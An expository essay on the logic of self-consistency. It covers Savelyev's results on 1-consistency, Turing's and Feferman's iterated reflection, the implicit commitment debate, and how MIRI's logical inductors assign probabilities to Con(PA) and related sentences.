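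Savelyev replaces consistency with *1-consistency*. A theory is 1-consistent if it is consistent, contains Robinson arithmetic, and meets the condition for ω-consistency whenever the property in question is one that a mechanical test can check. *2-consistency* makes the same demand for Π1 properties. Given a machine whose stable output F proves the axioms of PA, Savelyev constructs from its program a sentence α with these properties:

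- if F is 1-consistent, F does not prove α;
- if F is 2-consistent, F does not refute α;
- PA proves "if F is 1-consistent, then α".

It follows that if F is 1-consistent, it does not prove its own 1-consistency, since it would then prove α.

Savelyev builds α out of Turing machines, but when F is closed under deduction the diagonal lemma gives a shorter argument. Let α be equivalent to "α is not in F". Suppose α were in F. Then at some stage m the machine marks α with a plus and never afterwards with a minus. But F proves α, so F also proves that a minus comes at some stage after m. For each particular later stage, F proves by calculation that no minus comes then, so F is not 1-consistent. Therefore, if F is 1-consistent, α is not in F and so is true. This argument can be formalized in PA.

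For the cautious prover this means that, if PA is sound, it can prove that it never contradicts itself but not that it never asserts a false Σ1 sentence. The machine that gives up convergence ends up with all consequences of PA and the true Π1 sentences, which include Con(PA) and Con(PA + Con(PA)). It still lacks α, a true Π2 sentence, so the simplest truths it misses are Π2 rather than Π1.

Savelyev points out that consistency alone is too weak an assumption for such a theorem, because some complete and consistent extensions of PA are both Σ2 and Π2. The complete theory described earlier is one of them. It decides every sentence but is not 1-consistent.

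### Does such a machine know that it is consistent?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that the human mind is not a machine. Roughly, they reasoned that a consistent machine cannot prove its own consistency, whereas we can see that we are consistent. In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis vs The Turing Thesis*, a 2006 message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Hazen objected that they treat the formal axiomatic system as the only computational model of human mathematics. He recommended Jeroslow's article as the source of another model.

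A related message, *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis (long)*, argues that if we are machines, we will never know which ones, and so will never be able to recognise that the machine's output is consistent. A defender of Lucas and Penrose had compared this appeal to ignorance to a cartoon in which a scientist's blackboard of equations includes the step "Here a miracle occurs". The message replies that the ignorance follows almost inevitably from assumptions that a believer in mechanism would find plausible anyway.

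Martin Kaså examined Hazen's suggestion in a 2012 article, later included in his thesis, *Truth and Proof in the Long Run* (Kaså 2017). He found some merit in experimental logics as a model of human mathematics and was not persuaded by Lucas and Penrose, but he doubted that these logics have much bearing on whether a machine can know its own consistency.

The cautious prover supports his doubt. Suppose we insert "0 = 1" as the hundredth axiom in the list. The prover eventually drops it and every later axiom, and PA proves this prover consistent by the same short argument as before. The argument works for any list of axioms, so it doesn't show whether the axioms themselves are consistent. If Lucas and Penrose claim that we have insight into the consistency of the axioms we now accept, the cautious prover has no comparable insight. Hazen's objection still holds in a weaker form, though. A machine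 can correctly prove "whatever I settle on will be consistent", and a mathematician who expects to correct any errors may be claiming only that.

Savelyev applies the incompleteness theorems to humanity as a whole, treated as a machine that asserts and retracts arithmetical sentences by majority consensus. Savelyev starts from Gödel's argument that an idealised mathematician cannot be computable, consistent and able to solve every Diophantine problem (deciding whether a given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions), and objects that the idealisation itself may introduce uncomputability. The answers that an ordinary computer program eventually stops revising can correctly settle which programs halt, so a computable mind could produce an uncomputable body of knowledge in the long run.

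In Savelyev's version, if humanity's stable output is 1-consistent and proves PA, then either some human thinking is not computable or there is a particular true arithmetical sentence that humanity will never stably prove. Savelyev considers it "inconceivable" that the output is not 1-consistent, because human knowledge appears to converge on the truth. But convergence alone does not support 1-consistency. The machine that goes through all sentences in order also settles on an answer to every question, and its final answers are consistent with each other, yet at least one of them is a false Σ1 sentence.

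## Turning the guess into an axiom, and repeating

A machine that only guesses Con(T) can withdraw the guess if a contradiction turns up. It could instead add Con(T) to its axioms and prove things from it, but then it can no longer withdraw it. Whether adding the axiom is safe depends on T and on exactly what the axiom states.

### Three ways to add it

The simplest choice is to add Con(T) to T as an axiom. If T is sound, Con(T) is true, so the larger theory T + Con(T) is sound too. It proves statements that T cannot, such as "T does not prove 2 + 2 = 5". It also proves reflection for every Π1 sentence, since a consistent T proves no false Π1 sentences. But the machine now proves theorems in T + Con(T), and it cannot prove that this theory is consistent.

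One might try to avoid the regress with a single axiom that covers itself. Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, describes a construction of Kleene's that does this. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own code. So there is a program that prints all of T's axioms and also the sentence "the theory whose axioms this program prints is consistent". If we call the printed theory T\*, the extra axiom is Con(T\*). Two lines show that T\* is inconsistent:

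1. T\* proves Con(T\*), because Con(T\*) is one of its axioms.
2. T\* contains ordinary arithmetic and has a mechanical proof check, so by Gödel's second theorem it can prove Con(T\*) only if it is inconsistent.

The extra axiom is therefore false. T even refutes it, since "T\* proves a contradiction" is a true Σ1 sentence.

Willard calls a theory *self-justifying* if it proves its own consistency and is in fact consistent. Kleene's construction always produces a theory that proves its own consistency, but that theory is usually inconsistent. According to Willard, Pudlák showed that no consistent extension of Robinson arithmetic is self-justifying for ordinary proofs. This result doesn't apply to Willard's own theories because they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. He built them partly to explain how people find the confidence to prove theorems when no ordinary axiom system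 can assume its own consistency. His partial answer is that people can safely assume that whatever they prove holds at least for numbers of reasonable size.

The last case is U, which is PA plus the negation of Con(PA). U proves its own inconsistency, but it is consistent if PA is. In that case, the consistency guesser correctly settles on Con(U), but U + Con(U) is inconsistent. A true guess can therefore be unsafe to add, because the theory may already prove a falsehood that conflicts with it.

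T + Con(T) is consistent exactly when T does not prove its own inconsistency. This is a Π1 condition, so before adding Con(T), a machine can guess whether it holds, changing its guess at most once. But the check covers only one addition. Let V be PA plus the negation of Con(PA + Con(PA)). If PA is sound, V does not prove its own inconsistency, so V + Con(V) is consistent. But V + Con(V) proves its own inconsistency, because it proves that it contains PA + Con(PA), and one of its axioms is that PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent. A machine that starts from V therefore has a consistent theory after the first addition and an inconsistent one after the second. Similar theories stay consistent through any given number of additions and become inconsistent at the next.

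### Past every finite stage

If the theory T is sound, the machine can keep adding consistency statements. Stage 0 is T, stage 1 is T + Con(T), and each later stage adds the statement that the previous stage is consistent. Quinon (2020), in *The Anti-Mechanist Argument Based on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, reports Krajewski's observation that adding these statements is purely mechanical, so being able to do it does not distinguish people from machines.

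There is no last finite stage, but one program can print the axioms of all the finite stages. The theory with all these axioms is stage ω. It does not prove its own consistency either, and adding the statement that it is consistent gives stage ω + 1. Stage ω + ω comes after ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and stage ω² comes after ω, ω + ω, ω + ω + ω and so on. The numbers that count the stages are called *ordinals*.

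Turing (1939) introduced such sequences in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998) defines an *ordinal logic* as a uniform method for assigning a theory to each ordinal description that a program can use. Turing knew that no mechanical system could prove all truths about numbers. He hoped to confine the non-mechanical part of mathematics to one kind of judgement, recognising that a given description really describes an ordinal.

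The descriptions matter because a consistency statement refers to a theory through a program that prints its axioms. Each finite stage has one standard description. A description of ω is a program that lists descriptions of ever higher finite stages, so ω has many. They all give the same theorems at stage ω, but their consistency statements are about different programs, and T may be unable to prove these statements equivalent.

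Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence, including those that PA + Con(PA) cannot prove, there is a description of ω + 1 whose theory proves it. Since ω + 1 is only one step after the limit of the finite stages, this result seems useful for a machine searching for unprovable truths.

### Where the answer is hidden

A simpler construction shows how this works. Suppose a program prints the axioms of PA and, between axioms, tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on. If it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, it prints "0 = 1" as an extra axiom. S is the theory whose axioms the program prints.

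If Goldbach's conjecture is true, S has exactly the axioms of PA. PA proves that if the conjecture is false, S is inconsistent. So PA + Con(S) proves Goldbach's conjecture. Con(S) looks like an ordinary statement of PA's consistency, but it also implies that the program never prints "0 = 1". To be sure of Con(S), one must already know that the conjecture is true.

Turing could not use "0 = 1" as an axiom, because his stages may grow only by the prescribed additions. He got the contradiction from a theory that asserts its own consistency, as T\* does. Let p be the Π1 sentence "every number passes the test F". The recursion theorem gives a program d that lists stages as follows:

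1. It tests 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn.
2. As long as every number up to n passes, the nth entry on its list is stage n.
3. If some number fails, the next entry is the stage immediately after d itself.

The theory at d contains the axioms of all the listed stages. If p is true, the third step never happens, and d correctly describes ω. If p is false, the theory at d also contains the axioms of the stage after d, one of which states that the theory at d is consistent. The theory at d then proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent.

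We can formalize this reasoning in T, so T proves "if p is false, the theory at d is inconsistent". The stage after d has the axiom "the theory at d is consistent" and therefore proves p. If p is true, this stage is ω + 1.

The construction also works when p is false, because the stage after d is then inconsistent and so proves p. The proof gives a machine reason to accept p only if the machine has established that d describes ω, which is the case exactly when p is true. *Truth and Turing* therefore calls the apparent insight into mathematical knowledge "illusory". Turing himself remarked that his method could prove Fermat's last theorem, if true, but only because accepting a formula as the description of an ordinal in effect assumes the theorem.

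Guessing whether d describes ω doesn't help an inductive machine, because it could use the same tests to guess p directly.

If T is sound, the correctly described stages together prove exactly what follows from T and the true Π1 sentences. When T is PA, the same theorems are also the stable output of the machine that accepts every proof from Π1 sentences it has not yet refuted. Although a program can list the theorems of any one stage, no program can list the combined theorems of all the correctly described stages.

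### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing hoped that his method would also prove every true Π2 sentence. His own stages added a restricted form of reflection, which is stronger than Con(T). Feferman showed in 1962 that even if each stage adds "if the previous stage proves p, then p" for every sentence p, some true Π2 sentences remain unprovable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* derives this by noting that such stages prove only what follows from T together with the true Π1 sentences.

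To see why, suppose this holds for the previous stage, and take the new axiom for some p. If the previous stage does not prove p, then "the previous stage does not prove p" is a true Π1 sentence that implies the axiom. If the previous stage does prove p, then by assumption p follows from T and true Π1 sentences, and so does the axiom. The consequences of T and the true Π1 sentences form a Σ2 set, so they cannot include every true Π2 sentence without including a false one.

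Feferman obtained a much stronger result by using *uniform reflection*. For a formula F(x), this is the axiom

"for every x, if T proves F(x), then F(x)",

where the x inside "T proves F(x)" stands for the numeral of a particular number. Uniform reflection bridges the gap between the instances of a statement and the statement itself. With "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1" as F(x), it yields Con(T), because T proves that it proves every instance.

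Feferman's *completeness theorem* states that if each stage adds uniform reflection for the previous ones, every true sentence of arithmetic is a theorem of some stage. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) explains the idea of his proof. Logicians already knew that every arithmetical truth has an infinite proof that a program can generate, if one may infer "for every x, F(x)" from the premises F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. Feferman imitated this rule by repeating uniform reflection along a carefully chosen description of an ordinal.

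His argument is difficult, and Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a simpler one. They describe the sequence of stages by a computable order, in which a program determines which of two items comes first. The order is a *well-order* if it contains no infinite descending sequence. Their proof has three steps:

1. For any arithmetical sentence p, they construct a computable order L that is a well-order exactly if p is true. They start from a tree of finite attempts to build a systematic refutation of p. The tree has an infinite branch exactly if p is false, and L arranges the points of the tree so that an infinite branch becomes an infinite descent.
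2. They show that PA proves p if it may also use induction along L. In this form of induction, a property holds of every item if it holds of each item whenever it holds of all earlier ones.
3. They show that repeating uniform reflection along L, with one extra item at the end, yields induction along L.

In the third step, Pakhomov and colleagues assume that PA proves the claim they want, and derive the claim from this assumption. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves the claim without the assumption. Within the argument, each stage proves induction up to any particular earlier item c. Uniform reflection turns "for every earlier c, induction up to c is provable" into "for every earlier c, induction up to c holds", which gives the next case.

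Turing's trick reappears in the first step, since L is a well-order exactly if p is true.

Feferman's original proof used ordinals up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues show that ordinals below ω^ω are enough, where ω^ω is the first ordinal after ω, ω², ω³ and so on. No smaller bound works for all arithmetical truths. The length needed depends on the number of quantifiers and on the kind of description:

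| True sentences to be proved | Sufficient length with a computable order | Sufficient length with descriptions of Turing's kind |
|---|---|---|
| Π1 | 2 | ω + 1 |
| Π3 | ω + 1 | ω² + 1 |
| Π5 | ω² + 1 | ω³ + 1 |
| Π(2n + 1) | ωⁿ + 1 | ωⁿ⁺¹ + 1 |

From Π3 on, the lengths in the middle column are the best possible. For instance, some true Π2 sentence is not provable along any computable order of length ω or less. Pakhomov and colleagues suspect that the lengths in the last column are also the best possible but leave this open.

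Computable orders can be shorter because the program for even a finite order can encode whether a sentence is true. For a Π1 sentence, the program can start with a single item and test numbers one by one. If it finds a counterexample, it adds infinitely many items, arranged like the fractions, so that the order contains infinite descents. If the sentence is true, the order has only one item, but knowing that it has only one requires knowing that the sentence is true. Turing's kind of description doesn't allow this, because each finite stage has only one description.

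If any description of the number of repetitions is allowed, every arithmetical truth can be proved in fewer than ω^ω repetitions, so the number needed to prove a sentence is a poor measure of its difficulty. Pakhomov and colleagues add that the measure works for natural descriptions, those not designed around a particular sentence.

No finite number of nested limits would let a machine recognise the correct descriptions. A sentence is true exactly if some correctly described stage proves it, so if arithmetic could define the set of correct descriptions, it could also define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Feferman also proved that some single paths through the descriptions have stages that together prove every arithmetical truth. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that such a path is too complex to define even by an arithmetical condition preceded by "there is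 a set of numbers such that". Feferman emphasised that his theorem therefore has limited significance for what anyone can come to know.

### Does accepting T already commit one to Con(T)?

These theorems show what the added axioms prove, but they give no reason to accept the axioms. Many logicians think that anyone who accepts T already has such a reason. As *Truth and Turing* remarks, hardly anyone would work in PA while believing that Con(PA) is false. Feferman took reflection for T to be implicit in accepting T, and in 2015 Walter Dean gave the name *implicit commitment thesis* to the general idea that anyone who accepts a theory's axioms is also committed to certain statements that the axioms do not prove.

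Leon Horsten and Graham Leigh apply this idea to truth. One simple theory of truth has an axiom of the form "'p' is true if and only if p" for each sentence p of arithmetic. For any two particular sentences, the theory proves that their conjunction is true exactly when both are, but it does not prove the general law that this holds for all pairs of sentences. *Reflecting on believability* reports that adding uniform reflection makes the general law provable, so a person implicitly committed to reflection can obtain it from the simple axioms. *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories* quotes Horsten and Leigh's complaint that philosophers had put little effort into explaining what justifies reflection.

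In *A theory of implicit commitment*, Łełyk and Nicolai try to supply the explanation. They use two principles, which *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) calls invariance and reflection. Roughly, invariance means that restating a theory does not change its commitments if a weak arithmetic can verify that the restatement adds nothing. Reflection means that if a theory's axioms demonstrably include every instance of a general statement, anyone who accepts the theory is committed to the general statement.

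Together, these principles yield uniform reflection for T. For each number n, T proves "if n codes a proof of p, then p". Adding all these theorems as axioms only restates T, so by invariance the commitments stay the same. The axioms now include every instance of "for every x, if x codes a proof of p, then p", so the general statement is a commitment too, and it amounts to "if T proves p, then p". T's own rules do not allow this step from the instances to the general statement. The same argument works for formulas with a variable.

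Cezary Cieśliński adds a predicate for "is believable" to the language, with rules for using it, and derives that reflection for T is believable. Roughly, his rules also allow one to infer that a general statement is believable from the fact that all its instances are. Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* uses the notion of mathematical certainty to argue for a commitment to Con(T), as Gödel did in his 1951 lecture.

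Dean objected that a person's reason for accepting T may not support anything beyond T. William Tait, for example, holds that a weak theory called primitive recursive arithmetic proves exactly the theorems of finitary mathematics, which makes no appeal to infinite totalities. On this view, if someone accepts the theory because it is finitary, that reason does not extend to its consistency statement, which the theory does not prove. Daniel Isaacson similarly treats PA as the theory of what we can see to be true from our grasp of the natural numbers alone. Colclough (2024) likewise finds the thesis incompatible with the view that one may rationally accept a theory and nothing beyond its logical consequences.

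One reply to Dean is that anyone who accepts T is committed to a minimum, such as the truth of T's axioms, but whether they are also committed to reflection depends on why they accept T. This seems right for Tait's case, but accepting it means giving up the claim that everyone who accepts T is committed to Con(T).

Another objection is that accepting a reasonable theory might commit one to every sentence. Anyone who accepts U would be committed to Con(U), and hence to a contradiction. That may be right for U, since a person who accepts it uses PA's axioms while believing that they lead to a contradiction. The case of V is less obvious, because the contradiction appears only in the second round. To be sure that a theory is safe to accept, one would have to know that no later round produces a contradiction, which consistency alone does not guarantee.

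Implicit commitment and inductive evidence support Con(T) in different ways. Implicit commitment gives Con(T) whatever justification a person already has for T, but does not test T itself. Frege accepted his axioms and so was committed to their consistency, although they were inconsistent. An inductive machine would also have guessed at first that they were consistent, but it would eventually have found a contradiction and withdrawn the guess.

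The inductive machine also does not need to accept the theory it examines. Someone who doubts that infinite sets exist is not committed to the consistency of ZFC, but can still search for a contradiction and guess that there is none. Commitment, however, extends to reflection for every sentence, including Π2 sentences, for which no guessing method is right about all theories. A machine that relies on commitment must first accept T, and the implicit commitment thesis gives no reason to accept T.

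## Assigning probabilities: what a logical inductor believes about its own consistency

The consistency guesser can only answer yes or no. Mathematicians usually consider some unproven conjectures more likely than others, and change their minds gradually as partial results come in. A machine could do the same by giving each sentence a probability and adjusting it as it computes.

Ordinary probability theory is of little help here because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If B is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be just as certain of B, even without having calculated the digit. Only a reasoner that already knows every consequence of its axioms can obey this rule.

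In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replaced the rule with a weaker one that a program can follow. They call a process that follows the weaker rule a *logical inductor*.

### Prices, traders and exploitation

The definition treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 70% corresponds to a price of 70 cents. There are three components:

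- A theorem prover for a theory T adds to a list of theorems every day, and each theorem of T eventually appears on the list.
- A *market* is a program that computes a price Prₙ(p) between 0 and 1 for each day n and each sentence p.
- A *trader* has a strategy for each day, which states how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell at that day's prices. The amounts may depend on all prices so far, including that day's, but they must vary continuously with them.

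The theorem prover will never prove or disprove some sentences, so we need a way to value shares in them. A *world* labels every sentence true or false, consistently with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A world is *open* on day n if it labels as true every theorem listed by then. A trader's net worth on day n can differ between open worlds. The trader *exploits* the market if its net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound across all days and the worlds open on each day.

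A market is a logical inductor over T if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

For example, suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the theorem prover lists the sentence on day 10. A trader buys one share a day.

| End of day | Total paid | Lowest net worth in an open world | Highest net worth in an open world |
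|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50, and its gains have no limit. It therefore exploits this market, which is not a logical inductor.

Traders can also profit from sentences that the theorem prover never settles. If Con(PA) costs 50 cents and its negation 30 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents. Exactly one of them is worth $1 in every world, so the trader gains 20 cents without risk and can repeat this every day. In a logical inductor, the two prices must therefore approach a total of $1. But a trader who buys only the negation, at a steady 30 cents, does not exploit the market, because its losses grow without limit in the worlds where Con(PA) is true, and the theorem prover never rules those worlds out.

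### Setting prices that no trader can exploit

The market has to set its prices to account for how traders will react to them. If a strategy could switch abruptly from buying to selling as the price rose, the trader might profit at any price the market set. For example, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence that is true exactly if its price today is below 50 cents. A trader who bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would profit every time. The continuity requirement excludes this trader, because a strategy that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between.

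Suppose there are only two traders and one sentence. At price x, the first trader buys 0.6 − x shares and the second buys 2(0.3 − x), where a negative number means selling. Together they buy 1.2 − 3x shares, which is zero when x is 0.4. At that price, the first trader buys 0.2 shares from the second, so each can gain only what the other loses.

When many sentences are traded, a strategy for one may depend on the prices of all the others. Suitable prices still exist, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself leaves some point unmoved. Each point here is a list of prices for the sentences traded that day. The map raises the price of each sentence that the traders would buy on balance and lowers the price of each one they would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. At a point that the map doesn't move, the traders'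 orders for each sentence either cancel out or add up to buying at $1 or selling at $0, which can't make a profit in any world. A program can find a good enough approximation by trying lists of fractions until it reaches one at which the traders' combined profit on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The profits over all days then add up to at most $1.

There are infinitely many traders, so Garrabrant and colleagues combine them into one fund:

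1. A program lists all efficiently computable traders by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. Trader number k starts trading on day k, so only finitely many are active on any day.
2. For each budget of b dollars, where b is a positive whole number, the fund includes a copy of trader k. It scales down the copy's trades so that the copy never loses more than b dollars in any open world.
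3. The fund multiplies this copy's trades by 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ and adds up the results. On a given day, all copies of a trader with large enough budgets trade alike, so a program can calculate the sum.

With these weights, the copies together can't lose more than $2. If some trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too, and so would the fund, since a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited. But the market sets its prices so that the fund gains at most $1. Therefore, no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, so it is a logical inductor.

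### Confidence in every finite search

The other properties of logical inductors have similar proofs, which describe a trader who would exploit any market without the property. For example, the price of each sentence converges (Theorem 4.1.1 in *Logical Induction*). If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Unlike a guess in the limit, a price may keep changing every day as long as it approaches a single value. We write Pr(p) for the value that the price of p approaches.

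These limiting probabilities are *coherent* (Theorem 4.1.2), meaning that they obey the laws of probability and every theorem of T has probability 1. The negation of a theorem therefore has probability 0, and B is at least as probable as A whenever T proves that A implies B.

Theorem 4.2.1 concerns how quickly a logical inductor comes to believe theorems. Suppose a program can efficiently write out a list of sentences p₁, p₂, p₃, … that are all theorems of T. Then Prₙ(pₙ), the probability of the nth sentence on the nth day, tends to 1, even if the theorem prover needs far longer than n days to reach pₙ. If the price of pₙ on day n were below 90 cents for infinitely many n, a trader could repeatedly buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof and gain at least 10 cents, without ever having more than $1 at stake.

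Let f be any computable function, and let pₙ be the sentence "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols". If PA is consistent, each pₙ is a theorem of PA. The sentence is short because it contains a definition of f, not the number f(n) written out. By Theorem 4.9.2, Prₙ(pₙ) tends to 1 for an inductor over PA. This holds however fast f grows. If f(n) is a tower of n tens (10, 10¹⁰, 10 to the power 10¹⁰ and so on), even Pudlák's proofs of these sentences, whose length is polynomial in f(n), soon become too long to write down.

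Theorem 4.9.3 extends this to every consistent theory, including theories stronger than PA. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor over PA becomes confident that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols. PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, but it can prove the result of any finite search through ZFC's proofs.

Garrabrant and colleagues concede that these two theorems are not impressive on their own, because a program that assumes consistency until it finds a contradiction satisfies them too. The inductor outperforms such a program at recognizing *inconsistent* theories. If a program can efficiently list inconsistent theories T₁, T₂, T₃, …, then by Theorem 4.9.4 the probability the inductor assigns on day n to Tₙ being inconsistent tends to 1.

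To see the difference, let Gₙ be a program that calculates the Goodstein sequence starting from n and halts when it reaches 0. Goodstein's theorem states that every such sequence reaches 0. PA can prove this for each n separately but not for all n at once. Let Tₙ be PA plus "Gₙ never halts". Each Tₙ is inconsistent, because PA proves that Gₙ halts. The guesser has to search each Tₙ afresh for a contradiction, while the inductor generalises from earlier cases. From some n on, the inductor assigns a probability above 99% to "Tₙ is inconsistent" on day n, however long the shortest contradiction is.

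### The probability of Con(PA)

The inductor's confidence in Con(PA), by contrast, does not approach 1. By Theorem 4.6.2, which Garrabrant and colleagues call *non-dogmatism*, Pr(p) is less than 1 if T does not prove p, and greater than 0 if T does not refute p. If PA is sound, it neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), so for an inductor over PA the probability of Con(PA) converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

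The proof again describes a trader. Suppose the probability of Con(PA) tended to 1, so that the price of its negation tended to 0. A trader could buy one share of the negation when it costs less than 50 cents, another when it costs less than 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would spend less than $1 in total but acquire an unlimited number of shares. Since PA never refutes the negation, there is always an open world in which every share is worth $1. The trader's net worth in such worlds has no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

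If PA is consistent, nobody will ever find the contradiction that would make this trader's shares pay, so the trader loses its money. It counts as exploiting the market only because the definition of exploitation also includes profits in worlds where PA is inconsistent, as long as PA has not ruled them out. These worlds correspond to the nonstandard models in which Con(PA) fails. The inductor ends up certain of "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" for each number n, but it still assigns some probability to such worlds.

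A logical inductor can accept finite consistency statements about its theory while rejecting the theory's consistency. An example is an inductor over U, which is PA plus the negation of Con(PA). If PA is consistent, so is U, and by Theorem 4.9.2 the inductor becomes confident that U has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols, for every computable f. But U proves that it is inconsistent, so the inductor's probability for Con(U) tends to 0, even though U is consistent.

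The table compares the guesser with both inductors, assuming that PA is sound.

| Claim | Guesser's final answer | Inductor over PA | Inductor over U |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA has no contradiction with at most f(n) symbols (on day n) | yes | tends to 1 | tends to 1 |
| Con(PA) | yes | between 0 and 1 | tends to 0 |
| Con(U) | yes | same limit as Con(PA) | tends to 0 |
| Con(T) for an inconsistent T | no | tends to 0 | tends to 0 |

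In the third row, the inductor over PA gives both sentences the same limiting probability because PA proves that Con(U) and Con(PA) are equivalent.

The theorems put only weak limits on how probable Con(PA) becomes. Theorem 4.6.4 shows that the limiting probability of a sentence PA neither proves nor refutes is at least C × 2⁻ᵏ away from both 0 and 1. Here k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence, and C is a positive constant that does not depend on the sentence. For a sentence that needs 500 bits, 2⁻ᵏ is about 10⁻¹⁵¹, so the bound excludes almost nothing. Limiting probabilities of 20% and 99.99% for Con(PA) would both be compatible with it.

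Coherence does determine how some of these probabilities compare. Repeatedly adding consistency statements to PA produces a sequence of theories, one at each stage. PA proves that if PA + Con(PA) is consistent, then PA is consistent, but it does not prove the converse. There is therefore some probability that PA is consistent and PA + Con(PA) is not, which makes Con(PA + Con(PA)) strictly less probable than Con(PA). The probability of consistency drops again at every later finite stage. If PA is sound, however, these probabilities all stay above some fixed positive number by Theorem 4.6.3, because the consistency statements are jointly consistent with PA and a program can list them.

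Because the machine leaves Con(PA) uncertain, it can calculate how probable another sentence is *given* Con(PA), by dividing the probability that both hold by the probability of Con(PA). By Theorem 4.7.2, these conditional probabilities form a logical inductor over PA + Con(PA). The machine can thus reason as if it had adopted the axiom, while keeping its original probabilities in case a contradiction turns up. Conditioning on the negation instead produces an inductor over U. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the ability to condition in this way as a reason for non-dogmatism, since conditioning can go wrong once a reasoner has assigned an unrefuted sentence probability 0.

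### Gaifman's condition

In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman proposed a condition under which checking instances does lead to certainty. For limiting probabilities, it requires

Pr(for every x, F(x)) = the limit of Pr(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)) as n grows.

If "for every x, F(x)" is a true Π1 sentence, PA proves each instance by calculation. Every finite conjunction of instances then has probability 1, so Gaifman's condition requires the general sentence to have probability 1 too. If PA is consistent, Con(PA) is a true Π1 sentence, but logical inductors over PA give it a limiting probability below 1, so they violate the condition. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues described probabilities that satisfy it, but no program can approximate them.

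No program can approximate any coherent probabilities that satisfy the condition for Π1 sentences. The following argument shows that this is impossible even if we only require every true Π1 sentence to have a probability above 90%.

Suppose some computable, coherent market did this in the limit. We can turn it into a guesser that starts with "no" for every sentence, switches to "yes" when the price rises above 60 cents, and switches back when it falls below 40 cents. Since prices converge, the guesser changes its answer to each sentence only finitely many times. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence d that PA proves equivalent to "the guesser does not settle on yes about d".

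- If the guesser answers "no" about d at every stage from t on, the statement that it does so is a true Π1 sentence and has a probability above 90%. It implies d, so d is at least as probable, and the guesser should have settled on "yes".
- If it answers "yes" at every stage from t on, the corresponding Π1 sentence implies that d is false. So d has a probability below 10%, and the guesser should have settled on "no".

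Lowering the threshold from 90% to 1% does not help. Suppose every true Π1 sentence had a limiting probability of at least 1%. A conjunction of true Π1 sentences is equivalent to a single true Π1 sentence, so its probability would also be at least 1%. As we add true Π1 sentences to the conjunction, its probability can lose a tenth of its value only finitely many times before it drops below 1%. So some conjunction c loses less than a tenth of its probability whichever true Π1 sentence we add next. Every true Π1 sentence then has a probability above 90% given c, and the argument for the 90% threshold applies to the probabilities conditional on c. The same reasoning works for any positive threshold.

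This limits how well an inductor can imitate the consistency guesser, which is right about every consistent theory. If a machine asserts Con(T) whenever the inductor gives it a probability above some fixed threshold, it will fail for some consistent theory, whatever the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, for example, some true Π1 sentence p has a limiting probability below 1%. PA proves that if PA + p is consistent, then p holds, so the limiting probability of Con(PA + p) is no higher than that of p. The machine therefore never settles on asserting Con(PA + p), even though PA + p is consistent if PA is sound, since PA's axioms and p are then all true.

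### The theorem of Sawin and Demski

A machine might instead keep its trust in Π1 sentences and relax coherence. The mathematicians Will Sawin and Abram Demski found that this also has a price. Their result, from a workshop in July 2013 according to MIRI's *New report* (2014), is that computable probabilities which come to believe every true Π1 sentence will come to disbelieve some true Π2 sentence. They also assumed some coherence, though Garrabrant and colleagues describe the amount as very weak. The following conditions are enough:

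1. A program computes Prₙ(p) for each day n and each sentence p, and these values converge to a limit Pr(p).
2. Pr(p) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence p.
3. "Some number has property F" is at least as probable as "n has property F", for each number n. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to at most 1.

Under these conditions, some true Π2 sentence has probability 0.

This holds because every true Σ2 sentence, "some number has property F", follows from a true Π1 sentence, "n has property F", for some n. The Π1 sentence has probability 1, so by the third condition the Σ2 sentence does too, and its negation has probability 0. Every false Π2 sentence is equivalent to the negation of a true Σ2 sentence, so it has probability 0.

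Now suppose every *true* Π2 sentence had a positive probability. A Π2 sentence would then be true if and only if, for some k, its probability stays above 1/k from some day on. This is a Σ2 condition, so every Π2 property would also be Σ2, which is false. At least one true Π2 sentence must therefore have probability 0.

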